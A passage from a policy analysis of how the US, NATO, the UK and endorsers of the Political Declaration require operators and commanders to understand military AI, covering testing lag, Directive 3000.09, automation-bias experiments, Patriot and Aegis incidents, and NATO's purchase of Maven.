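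If vendors release models faster than the department can test them, the test reports will always describe older models. Suppose a new version comes out every six weeks and a full test takes ten. A single team that starts testing version 1 on its release finishes in week 10 and moves on to version 2, which is already out. When it finishes that test in week 20, version 4 has been out for two weeks. From then on, even if the team always tests the newest version next, its latest complete report is one to three releases behind. Users therefore have to choose between the latest model and a fully tested one. Wood and Hamilton describe the same mismatch in weapons, where testing one version can take longer than developing the next.

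The case for speed is partly about safety, because a tested model becomes less reliable when battlefield conditions change. If the enemy starts hanging screens on their tanks, a classifier that used to miss 4% of them may miss 40%, and its test results will hold only for the earlier conditions. An untested version trained on last week's pictures could well be safer. Wood and Hamilton note that fielded models benefit from retraining on current data from the theatre, and that Ukraine has adapted its equipment in days. The directive also provides for such updates by requiring testers to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's autonomy on new data. The January strategy goes further, stating that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning models whose behaviour does not quite match what their users intend.

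In a June 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a hasty rewrite of the directive could endanger American troops and allies, and asked how the department would reduce the risk if it compressed testing (Gallego, 2026). His concern is reasonable, because a drone that switches from one target vehicle to another near the front may switch to a friendly one. Wood and Hamilton add that many rules that look unnecessary exist because of past accidents, some of them deadly. They also expect late testing to cause delays, because engineers who learn of a defect just before deployment must redo every version they have built on top of it.

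Both sides are right about some systems. A month of testing is ample for a language model that drafts routine letters, because if an update makes it worse, somebody just has to correct more letters. But if an update makes a drone worse at telling a tank from a tractor, people may die before anyone notices the pattern. The unit could install a retrained classifier on the drone within days, once it had passed the stored tests and a few flights, and keep every old restriction until new tests justified relaxing it. That would give the troops most of the benefit against the new screens. The quick tests could still miss a failure introduced by the update, so somebody would have to collect results from the field and run the longer tests.

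Wood and Hamilton propose that militaries place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review happens during development instead of at the end. An adviser could tell the drone's designers in the first month that the weapon will have to work near civilian traffic, and the designers could collect pictures and plan flights accordingly. But the companies would decide whether to ask for the advice and whether to take it. The advisers could help a company prepare for the tests, but independent testers would still have to run them. The office that oversees those testers now has about half the staff it had at the start of 2025.

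## Training and displays that inform operators and commanders

Once testers know that a drone picks the wrong vehicle about one time in seven near traffic, someone has to tell the operator before he launches it. A course can teach him this, written procedures can forbid launches near traffic, and his screen can warn him that another vehicle is close to the target. Measure G of the Political Declaration relies on training, on the assumption that people who understand a system's limits will be less prone to automation bias. Experiments partly support that assumption, but they don't show that teaching people about AI is enough.

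### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2023 text of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, still the latest public version, requires the head of each military service to certify that operators of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon have received training in its capabilities, doctrine and procedures, so that they can exercise appropriate judgment and use it lawfully. The service head must also set up training and doctrine, and review them periodically, to ensure that operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it.

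The directive clearly requires functional understanding, and it explicitly includes commanders, whom the "traceable" principle covers only by inference. But its certification requirement applies only to operators, so no one has to certify that the commander who approves a launch has completed the training.

A certificate also shows that someone taught the operators, not that they learned. The rule is stricter for weapons that need the senior review. Before such a weapon is fielded, the three approving officials must verify that a demonstration has shown its training, doctrine and displays allow people to exercise appropriate judgment, and that operators and commanders use the training. The tank-hunting drone is semi-autonomous and does not need this review, so its operators need certificates, but no senior official has to see evidence that their course works.

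For some weapons, the operators' knowledge determines which rules apply. The directive's glossary treats a "fire and forget" missile as semi-autonomous if its operators follow procedures that make it likely that only their chosen targets will be in view when its seeker switches on. If an operator forgets the procedure, the same missile, with the same software, may choose among targets that nobody selected. Just Security adds that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

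A weapon's interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions they must take and which the system will take. It must also provide transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), called for "traceable" feedback and did not include the example of distinguishing the operator's actions from the system's. "Transparent" suits operators better because they need to see the status while using the system, whereas an investigator can trace it afterward.

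The requirement for feedback on status is modest, since the drone's screen could truthfully read "tracking" while the drone follows a tractor. The interface rules do not specifically require a warning when another vehicle comes within 200 metres of the tank, though that is when the operator most needs to remember the test report. Designers could add one if the drone can detect other vehicles reliably. Because the rules refer to "trained operators", a display can also comply even if it confuses a novice, so nobody can judge the display without knowing what the training covers.

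### What other users of military AI learn

Maven is not a weapon, so the directive's requirement to certify operators does not cover its users. The department may still train them well, but under another rule or by choice. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or field, was already using Maven in March. Maven had about 50,000 more users in September than in January. Giving each of these additional users a one-day course in classes of 25 would have taken 2,000 classes, or about 250 a month. A large military could do that, but it would need many instructors who knew the software well and could revise the course whenever the software changed.

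The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, an early user of Maven, takes a more thorough approach by having operators and software engineers develop its tools together. *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that others study this approach. An analyst who works beside an engineer can ask why the software marked a barn as a launcher, and the engineer hears about the fault the same day. CSET also recommends that the CDAO provide the combatant commands with data and evaluation teams, which could measure error rates where the troops are fighting. Analysts probably learn a system's limits better by working with engineers than in a classroom, but there are too few engineers to do this with 100,000 users.

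Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would have the Pentagon revise the directive to cover mission planning. Depending on how the Pentagon wrote the revision, the rules on training and displays could then apply to software like Maven.

The department's AI training also extends beyond particular systems and differs by group. Under the directive, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering develops curricula and certification for the people who test autonomous weapons. The United States Military Academy at West Point teaches the fundamentals of AI to all its cadets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes a programme that covers working with AI tools, responsible use and decision-making.

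In NSPM-11, the White House gave the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary until 3 October 2026 to put an "AI for National Security Curriculum" into effect for the wider workforce. The curriculum must ensure that "relevant personnel" can use AI systems in line with the applicable guidance and that they keep up with the current AI frontier, including its capabilities and limitations.

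The wording resembles measure G, but measure G requires people to understand the limits of the systems they use or approve. Someone who keeps up with the AI frontier will know that language models sometimes invent details. An analyst who has a model summarise intercepted messages also needs to know how often the version she uses gets a unit's location wrong. A general course can prepare her to understand that error rate but can't provide it. The memorandum does not define "relevant personnel" either, and it does not require an examination.

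### The revised targeting doctrine

Targeting doctrine, the military's guidance on how to choose and attack targets, would be a natural place to specify what a commander must know about software that proposes targets. The Pentagon approved a revised joint doctrine in April 2026 but has not published it. According to Bloomberg, which saw internal documents, a person starts every action under the existing procedures, whereas the new doctrine describes AI that starts some steps itself while a person supervises (relayed in Amoussou, 2026, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*).

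Amoussou's account mentions supervision but nothing the supervisor is required to know. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously and that military leaders decide on the use of force. That statement does not cover how much those leaders must know first. Some of the new text in the joint targeting publication may become public indirectly, because the U.S. Air Force's own targeting publication incorporates updates from it, according to the *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026).

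If the doctrine works as Amoussou describes, a supervisor will need to know more than the person she replaces. Someone who starts each step has to make a decision before anything happens, whereas a supervisor has to notice when the software has started the wrong step or failed to start one it should have, and there may be nothing on the screen to prompt her to look.

### Whether knowing about AI reduces over-reliance

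*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest relevant experiment, had mixed results. It surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify pictured aircraft as belonging to their own country's military or to an enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most of the ten rounds, an adviser recommended an answer after participants gave their own, and they could then switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

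Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, using a quiz and questions about their familiarity and experience with it. After advice from the algorithm, people with the least background switched 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

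Giving everyone in a military a short introduction to AI might therefore make some of them rely on it more. But the survey is only weak evidence for this, because nobody took a course and people who already knew more may have differed in other ways. Few participants had high scores, either. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly.

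A more basic problem is that Horowitz and Kahn counted every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. In practice, participants got an average of 2.65 pictures out of 5 right, when guessing would give 2.5. People who do little better than chance have little reason to stick with their first answer, so changing it may not be a sign of bias. The results are therefore better evidence of who relies on an algorithm than of who relies on it too much.

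### The West Point experiment

A later study distinguishes the algorithm's good advice from its bad advice. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who had also attended university and were no older than 25. To measure automation bias, they used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the algorithm's advice against the picture.

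Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and civilians did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. In the study's statistical model, the estimated rates for rounds with wrong advice were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. By both measures, cadets made this mistake less than half as often as civilians.

The cadets knew more about AI, but that does not seem to explain the difference. Once the model controlled for group, background in AI and trust in it did not predict the mistake. Practice scores didn't either, although the cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right and the civilians 52%. The difference could instead come from the cadets' military training, the way West Point selects them, or how seriously they took a survey that their course director had sent them. The civilians had also answered three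 years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helps, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. A stronger test would randomly assign some cadets to take the training before the experiment and others after it.

The study also reports that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. These figures probably overstate how much either group distrusted the algorithm. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched. For the cadets they analysed 516 rounds, almost exactly the number to expect if they included every easier round with an algorithm as adviser:

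236 cadets × 5 rounds × 0.44 ≈ 519

Many of the "rejections" must therefore be rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. This makes the experiment poor evidence about whether cadets refuse good advice, though it is good evidence about whether they accept bad advice.

Information about an adviser's testing, which a display could show, affected how often cadets switched but made little difference to civilians. Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers had described the adviser, human or algorithm, as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they had described it as still in testing. The civilian rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets adjusted their trust to what they knew about the adviser, as the Declaration's drafters would want. This didn't help them in the experiment, because the researchers had made the "tested" advisers wrong just as often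 as the others. Operators who rely on an out-of-date test report would have the same problem.

The experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software gave no alert. A supervisor under the revised targeting doctrine could easily make such an error. The experiment also relied on cadets answering a 12-minute survey, whereas an analyst may look at thousands of recommendations over several months and find nearly all of them correct.

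That experience may itself create the bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with software that was consistently accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. For example, 98% of the truck recogniser's flags near the front are correct, so an analyst there sees about one false flag in 50 and gets used to accepting the flags. If her unit then moves to the road where half the flags are wrong, she needs to drop a habit that worked well near the front, and a slide showing the error rates may not be enough to make her do so.

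### Explanations and confidence scores on the screen

Designers could have the display give a reason for each flag, but the evidence that this reduces over-reliance is not encouraging. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by G. Romeo and D. Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. A short label such as "tracked vehicle, gun barrel" may reassure an analyst without giving her anything to check, and she may not have time to work through a page of technical detail.

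A design that follows the review's advice might have the analyst classify the vehicle before it shows her the software's answer. It could also put the unmarked picture next to the flag and have her point to the gun barrel. Both take time, perhaps ten seconds a flag, so the designers could reserve them for conditions in which testers found many errors.

A confidence score is quicker to read, but its meaning depends on how it was calculated. Suppose the recogniser's screen shows "98%" beside every flag because 98% of its flags in the test were correct. On the road with few military trucks, about half the flags are wrong, so that score is far too high. The display could correct for this if somebody entered the local mix of traffic, but the correction would be accurate only if the error rates measured in the test also held on that road.

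Many classifiers display the probability that their network calculates. This score depends on the training pictures and can be high for a wrong answer in unfamiliar terrain. To find out whether the score matches how often the software is right, testers have to collect the flags it scored at about 90% and count how many were correct, separately for each kind of condition.

Displays can also hide a weakness that several pieces of evidence share. Ray Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls that radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised his men to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. No AI was involved. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still wants a person to make the decision.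 His account suggests that a display should show which sources support an identification and which conflict with it. If it merges them all into one score, a commander can't tell whether three sensors agree independently or two of them are repeating the third.

### Patriot and Aegis

Trained crews have made fatal mistakes both by trusting automation and by overruling it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile and air defense batteries hit a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate friendly-fire incidents, killing both Tornado crew members and the F/A-18 pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures. An error in an automated decision aid started the chain of events, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed to it. Patriot's automated tracking and the system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones also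 failed.

The Patriot crews were trained, but their organisation had made reliance on the automation normal. More of the same training would probably not have saved the aircraft and might have strengthened that reliance. The crews needed to know when the software was likely to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, and they needed a procedure that made them check in those cases.

The opposite danger is that operators reject a system's correct output. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship used the Navy's Aegis, a combat system that defends ships against aircraft and missiles. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgment. Teaching crews to be more sceptical of Aegis would have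 been the wrong response.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people who argue for keeping a human in the loop are thinking of someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer's warning of an American missile launch to be false. But the crew of the Vincennes also overruled a machine, and they were wrong, so willingness to disagree is a poor measure of training. A better measure is whether people disagree when the machine is likely to be mistaken.

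*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines air-defence incidents in the Army and the Navy alongside accidents with cars and airliners. It warns that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors, and recommends improving training, design and processes together. Directive 3000.09 provides for all three. But the directive exempts operator-supervised defences of ships and occupied bases from the senior review, so the three officials would not have to verify the training for many new systems that do the same job as Patriot or Aegis. The services would still have to certify the operators.

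### Examining users and giving them time

A written test can show whether an analyst knows the recogniser's error rates. To find out whether she uses that knowledge, instructors need to watch her work with the software when it is wrong. They could show her 200 recorded flags, 40 of them false, and count how many false flags she accepts and how many correct ones she rejects. The table gives invented results for analysts who all scored full marks on the written test.

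| Analyst | False flags accepted (of 40) | Correct flags rejected (of 160) | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts nearly everything | 36 | 2 | 38 |
| Rejects nearly everything | 2 | 120 | 122 |
| Checks where the software is weak | 6 | 10 | 16 |

If the instructors counted only false flags accepted, they would give the best mark to the second analyst, who has made the software useless. Counting total mistakes is also imperfect, because a false flag that leads to a strike is far worse than a missed truck. The unit would have to decide how much worse before it set a pass mark. Forty false flags is also a small sample, so an analyst who caught all of them might still accept about 7% of false flags in the long run.

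People are more alert in an examination than in the fourth hour of a shift. Airport security services deal with this by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners check. A military could similarly plant fake targets in exercises and replays, but in live operations someone would have to ensure that a planted target was never passed to a weapon. To find out whether the training course made a difference, the unit could randomly choose half the analysts to be tested before the course and test the other half afterwards.

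Instructors should repeat the exercise with less time for each flag, because an analyst who does well with two minutes may do badly with ten seconds. Existing experiments provide little evidence of how fast performance declines. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer on an algorithm's advice in the harder rounds. But those rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so the effect of the shorter time limit alone is unknown. Relying more on the advice was also reasonable when a participant could not see enough of the aircraft to identify it.

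The pressure on real users is growing as AI speeds up targeting. The US commander in the Iran campaign said that AI speeds up processes that used to take hours or even days, and that humans still authorise the strikes, Defence Industry Europe reported. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes software meant to supply targets even faster. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may outrun people's ability to authenticate its results, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). In *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, an Army officer who works with AI, describes a similar risk that reviewers will increasingly validate a model's logic without independently challenging it.

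A headquarters can use the time that faster software saves to check targets. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people on eight-hour shifts had to review 340 targets a day, the average rate in the Iran campaign, each target would get about 28 minutes of one person's time, provided they did nothing else. With 100 people, each target would get well over two hours. Commanders can therefore allow more time per target by assigning more reviewers or approving fewer targets, though neither is easy if the enemy is about to move.

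When analysts have no time to think about each recommendation, training has to prepare commanders to set rules beforehand. A commander who knows that the recogniser is unreliable on dirt tracks at harvest time can order that every flag there needs a second drone's picture before anyone acts on it. A tired analyst can follow that rule in seconds without remembering why it exists. The commander must also make sure that a second drone is available, or her analysts will have to choose between ignoring the rule and letting the trucks go.

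## How NATO and the Declaration's endorsing states apply their clauses

The Pentagon can apply its understanding clause through a weapons directive, test offices and certified courses. NATO and the states that endorsed the Political Declaration have far fewer shared ways to apply theirs. NATO's members own most of the alliance's weapons and train most of its troops, and the Declaration's endorsers have no common headquarters. In both groups, therefore, national defence ministries mostly decide what their commanders must know about an AI system.

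### NATO's review board and its certification standard

The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is NATO's main body for putting its six principles into practice. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024) dates the board to 2022. Each member country nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or a civil society group. According to NATO, the board shares good practice, guides the alliance's use of AI and writes "toolkits" that others can apply. Its published functions do not include inspecting, approving or withdrawing AI systems. The board must also avoid creating unnecessary barriers to adopting AI quickly.

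The board's influence depends on who owns the system. In NATO's own commands and agencies, project owners periodically assess their AI against the principles, and they must comply with a certification standard once the board issues one. The allies can choose whether to use the board's products. If a NATO headquarters owned the truck recogniser, someone there would have to complete a self-assessment, whereas the board could only recommend one if the Belgian army owned it.

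The board began work on the certification standard on 7 February 2023, and NATO expected it to finish by the end of that year. The standard would turn the principles into concrete checks, "notably" for governability, traceability and reliability. That list omits explainability, though the word "notably" allows for its inclusion. Explainability is also harder to certify, because an auditor can check whether a file names the source of the training pictures much more easily than whether an analyst received a correct reason for a flag. NATO planned a process standard, which certifies how people work. Such a standard could require a contractor to test the recogniser in rain and record the results without limiting the number of false flags.

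NATO missed the deadline. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (November 2024) still described the board as developing the standard. There is no public sign that NATO has since issued the standard or the toolkits, though it may have circulated them internally. If NATO has not issued the standard even internally, the duty to comply with it has never taken effect, and NATO's project owners need to satisfy only their own assessments.

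### The 2024 strategy and autonomous systems

NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 put more weight on speed and testing. In the published summary, NATO says it is vital to use generative AI, where applicable, as soon as possible, and wants measurable steps towards bringing AI into allied forces through its defence planning process. It also promises more standards, assessment templates and review processes for responsible AI. The summary mentions neither the review board nor the certification standard, but the British description from four months later suggests that work on the standard continued.

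The plans for testing are more specific. NATO wants to test AI across the alliance, using the centres affiliated with DIANA, its accelerator for defence technology. Allied facilities should be able to determine whether an application is safe and consistent with the principles under varied technical and operational conditions. This could help people understand a system more than a process certificate would, because a tester who tries a classifier in snow, for example, learns something a commander can use. However, NATO acknowledges that it first needs to know more about which skilled testers, laboratories and certification bodies exist. The summary also does not give test centres the power to demand a system that an ally has not submitted.

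NATO applies the same six principles to autonomous systems, and its plan for autonomy relies on the review board, among other means, to work out what they require of systems that use AI. For autonomous weapons, NATO also follows guiding principles that states endorsed in 2019 under a United Nations weapons convention. Those principles affirm that humanitarian law fully applies. The published plan adds no rule on what an operator must know, so an ally that buys the drone with the onboard tank classifier has no duty under the plan like the Pentagon's duty to certify operators.

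### Maven at NATO headquarters

NATO's purchase of Maven is a good test of its principle because NATO bought the software for its own military command and cannot leave compliance entirely to its members. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) completed the purchase from the American company Palantir on 25 March 2025. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) reports that going from outlining the requirement to acquiring the system took only six months, and that the agency expects the command to start using it within 30 days. The system's uses include targeting, and its AI includes large language models.

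NATO bought Maven without a competition. Rozouvan reports in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that the software was already in use in nine NATO countries. Their experience is some evidence that the platform works, but its error rates may be different on NATO's data and tasks.

NATO's version reached what the alliance calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) describes a year of extensive testing, including in several exercises, and a separate security accreditation for NATO's classified network. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs NATO's Task Force Maven, said the accreditation allowed NATO to use the system for everything, including missions. But security accreditation is about protecting information, and secure software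 can still misidentify vehicles. The exercises could have revealed such mistakes, but the published account mentions automated scripting and simulated enemy responses without giving error rates.

None of these accounts mentions a check for explainability or traceability. Under the review board's terms, the Maven project's owner should periodically assess the project's adherence to all six principles. There is no public evidence of such an assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether NATO did one privately or not at all.

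The people who run Maven do describe features that help with traceability. *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, an article in the magazine of AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, quotes Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI. He explains that if a country supplies an image marked "not for targeting", a metadata tag can keep it out of the targeting workflow. NATO no longer has to rely on each analyst to remember the restriction.

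The tag shows where an image may go, but not which pictures trained the model that analyses it. The tag also might not carry over to information that people take from the image. Suppose an analyst in another workflow spots a launcher in the picture and types its coordinates into a report. The ally's wishes are protected only if the report carries the same restriction. Lubecke says the protections stay cryptographically bound to a data object as it moves between systems, but typed coordinates may count as a new object.

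The variety of software on the platform makes functional understanding harder. Maven can run any AI model, including those of France's Mistral and America's Meta, and the troops who use it can build their own applications. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) reports just under 50 new applications and says David expected hundreds of people to be building software by the end of the year. If each of 50 applications could run on either of two models, testers would have to examine 100 combinations. David's task force had eight people at the time and planned to double, although Palantir's engineers and other NATO staff also work on the system.

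NATO's Maven now has more than 10,000 users, but little is public about what NATO teaches them. The Joint Warfare Centre (2025) describes a training event in August 2025 for more than 100 people, with one version for general participants and another for developers. It does not report whether either version covered the conditions in which the models fail. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre, or JAPCC, has also written a handbook to give NATO's commanders a clear understanding of AI, its military uses and its challenges.

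People at NATO have openly acknowledged gaps in understanding. In May 2024 Nguyen, an adviser at NATO headquarters, listed AI being "still a black box" among the main challenges, because it affects the trust of decision-makers and users. Janes quotes a Vice Admiral Morley as saying of the Maven purchase, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us." He was talking about its possible benefits, but a commander also has to learn its limitations.

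Some allies also object to Maven because they worry about depending on an American supplier. The Dutch House of Representatives has called for an alternative to Palantir within two years, and a senior French general asked whether his country should adopt Maven "blindly". David replies that NATO owns its data and controls every software update. That control also helps people understand the system, since the version they use should be the version that somebody tested. But owning the reports that go into Maven does not entitle NATO to see the data that trained a commercial language model.

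### What British policy requires people to understand

The rules that specify who must understand what are in national policy. The United Kingdom adopted AI principles for defence in June 2022, and one of them is called "understanding". *Understanding for AI in UK Defence*, part of a training tool made with the defence ministry's research laboratory, reproduces the text. AI systems and their outputs must be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals", and designers must build in ways to make this understanding possible.

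The British wording combines features of the US and NATO clauses. Like the US clause, it requires people to actually understand the software, so the ministry can't comply merely by showing that somebody could have understood it. Like the NATO clause, it requires developers to design for understanding, so they can't leave it entirely to instructors. It also expressly covers outputs, which neither of the other clauses mentions.

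The ministry turned the principle into instructions in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), whose first part is the November 2024 document mentioned earlier. In it, "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks recommended practice. The table lists the main rules on understanding. A risk owner is the person who answers for a particular risk, and each major defence organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer.

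| Who | What they need to understand | How strict the rule is |
|---|---|---|
| Risk owners | How uncertain a system's performance is, for example when conditions change quickly | They must understand it and communicate the risks |
| Risk owners and operators | The operating conditions for the AI | The project must define and communicate them |
| A senior officer whose organisation takes over a system | The risk of using it | He or she must understand and accept it |
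| A risk owner who wants to reuse a model | The model's assumptions, known errors and weaknesses | He or she must have access to the information |
| Users, and people who decide whether to use a system | How it behaves and performs, and its limitations | Training is "critical"; its planners should consider this need |
| Other groups that deal with the system | Whatever they need to do so responsibly | The project must identify the groups and work out the level |

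To apply the last row to the truck recogniser, a project team would list the analysts, the commander, the engineers and anyone else who deals with the software, then work out what each group does with it. An analyst would need the error rates for current conditions, while an engineer who retrains the model would need the old training data and test results.

British policy states the functional reading almost outright. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that it can be difficult or impossible to explain an individual decision in terms a person can follow, and considers the system's effectiveness and performance more important. It relies on testing to establish the overall risk. It also says that models "should" explain their outputs and report their uncertainty in terms each group can understand, but this is a recommendation, so a team can justify using an opaque recogniser.

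JSP 936 also deals with a weakness of functional understanding, which is that people may not notice when a system is operating outside the conditions in which it was tested. An AI system's *operational design domain* is the range of conditions for which its developers designed it. The ministry's staff must define this range, demonstrate that the system behaves safely outside it, and monitor the surroundings once the system is in use. If the recogniser's range is dry, open country, someone has to watch for rain and built-up areas, so the commander does not have to remember the limits alone. But monitoring works only for conditions somebody thought to include. A team that never suspected the recogniser was responding to dirt tracks would not watch for them.

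How much understanding is required still depends on the project, because the team that must provide it also works out how much each group needs. When the ministry published JSP 936, it had no set competency profiles for AI-specific roles, so two teams could reasonably expect different knowledge from operators doing the same job. If an application can't meet a requirement, the team may tailor the rules as long as it assesses and manages the added risk.

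The ministry called JSP 936 an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. The policy's second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not available to the public, according to the training tool's page on *JSP 936*. Some organisations had started to apply the policy before the November 2024 version appeared. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) name the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency among the first, and record a warning that responsible AI requires spending on training, skills and technical checks.

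The policy also applies to AI that Britain gets from other countries. The senior officer must be satisfied that the AI meets British policy, which includes obtaining a statement of ethical assurance. If British forces use Maven, a British official may therefore have to ask the questions about explainability that NATO has not answered in public. It is less clear whether the rule applies to a British officer who uses NATO's copy while serving at a NATO headquarters.

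### A Dutch framework for context

A British project team has to work out what understanding each system requires. Meerveld and Lindelauf, who work in data science for the Dutch defence ministry, divide military activity into 75 contexts to give NATO's members a shared starting point. One of their cases is software that defends a computer network on its own by detecting unusual traffic, isolating compromised machines and responding to attacks.

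Such an agent might, for example, guard an electricity grid against hostile acts. In the framework, this is a defensive, non-kinetic operation in cyberspace, in the "grey zone" between peace and war. The agent acts too fast for anyone to approve each step, so Meerveld and Lindelauf move accountability to the people who oversee it at a higher level. These overseers must ensure that the agent behaves predictably and that others can trace what it did. People need to understand what triggers the agent, how it makes decisions and where its limits are.

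Suppose the agent finds an intruder in a controller that also supplies a hospital. Isolating the controller would stop the intruder but might cut off the hospital's power. Even an excellent explanation would be too late if it reached the operator two seconds after the agent acted. The official who authorised the agent needed to know in advance that it could isolate that controller, so that she could forbid it. If the same agent guarded an army's own command network in a major war, she might accept more disruption and set fewer exceptions. In both cases, the explanation would still help people find out afterwards whether there had been an intruder at all.

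To work out the details for each context, Meerveld and Lindelauf propose that operators, planners, engineers, lawyers and ethicists discuss their options and record them in an online repository. A database of AI failures would add evidence and separate minor sensor errors from accidents with weapons. The next team defending a power grid could then start from earlier work.

Many missions fall into several of the 75 contexts at once. The framework helps people organise the argument about how much understanding is enough, but it does not calculate an answer, so they still have to decide. Meerveld and Lindelauf recommend the framework but do not report that NATO or the Dutch armed forces require anyone to use it.

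### The Declaration's endorsing states

The Pentagon's news service counted 47 endorsing states in late November 2023, soon after the Declaration took its current form. Those states promised to implement its measures, release appropriate information about how they do so, and keep discussing the subject. Each state decides what information is "appropriate", and the Declaration does not create a body to collect it or to compare states' efforts.

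The United States and the United Kingdom both endorsed the Declaration and have published rules that meet much of measure G. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, calls for operators and commanders to understand the limits of a weapon's autonomy. Britain's JSP 936 covers training for users and the people who decide whether to use a system, which closely matches measure G's "use or approve the use". The training should also help users adjust their trust to the conditions, and must include difficult cases that force people and machines to fall back on other ways of working. This is the part of JSP 936 closest to the Declaration's aim of reducing automation bias.

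Neither set of rules came from the Declaration. The Pentagon issued the current directive in January 2023, a month before the State Department launched the first version of the Declaration. The British principle dates from 2022, and JSP 936 does not list the Declaration among its references. These two states could endorse measure G because they already had similar policies or were developing them. The Declaration could make more difference in a state with no policy on military AI, where officials could use measure G as a first draft.

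A state may also comply in ways that outsiders cannot see. Marijan distinguishes internal transparency, where a military's own operators know how a system works, from external transparency, where other governments or the public receive information about it. Militaries are much more willing to provide internal transparency, partly because details about a system can show an enemy how to interfere with it. Measure G requires only internal transparency, so a navy could meet it by training every operator thoroughly without publishing anything about the course. A navy could also publish a good policy without training anyone.

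### What the REAIM summits added

A separate series of summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), has produced its own non-binding texts. The United States unveiled the Declaration at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced the *Blueprint for Action*, which acknowledges the Declaration as one of several parallel efforts (REAIM, 2024).

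The Blueprint's clause on understanding sets a higher standard than the Declaration's. It says that relevant personnel should be able to "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust the outputs" of military AI. Under the Declaration's measure G, an analyst has to know what the truck recogniser can and cannot do, but under the Blueprint she should also be able to explain why it flagged a particular truck. She often can't do this if the model is opaque. The Blueprint's next sentence calls for continued efforts to improve explainability and traceability, which suggests that the drafters knew this.

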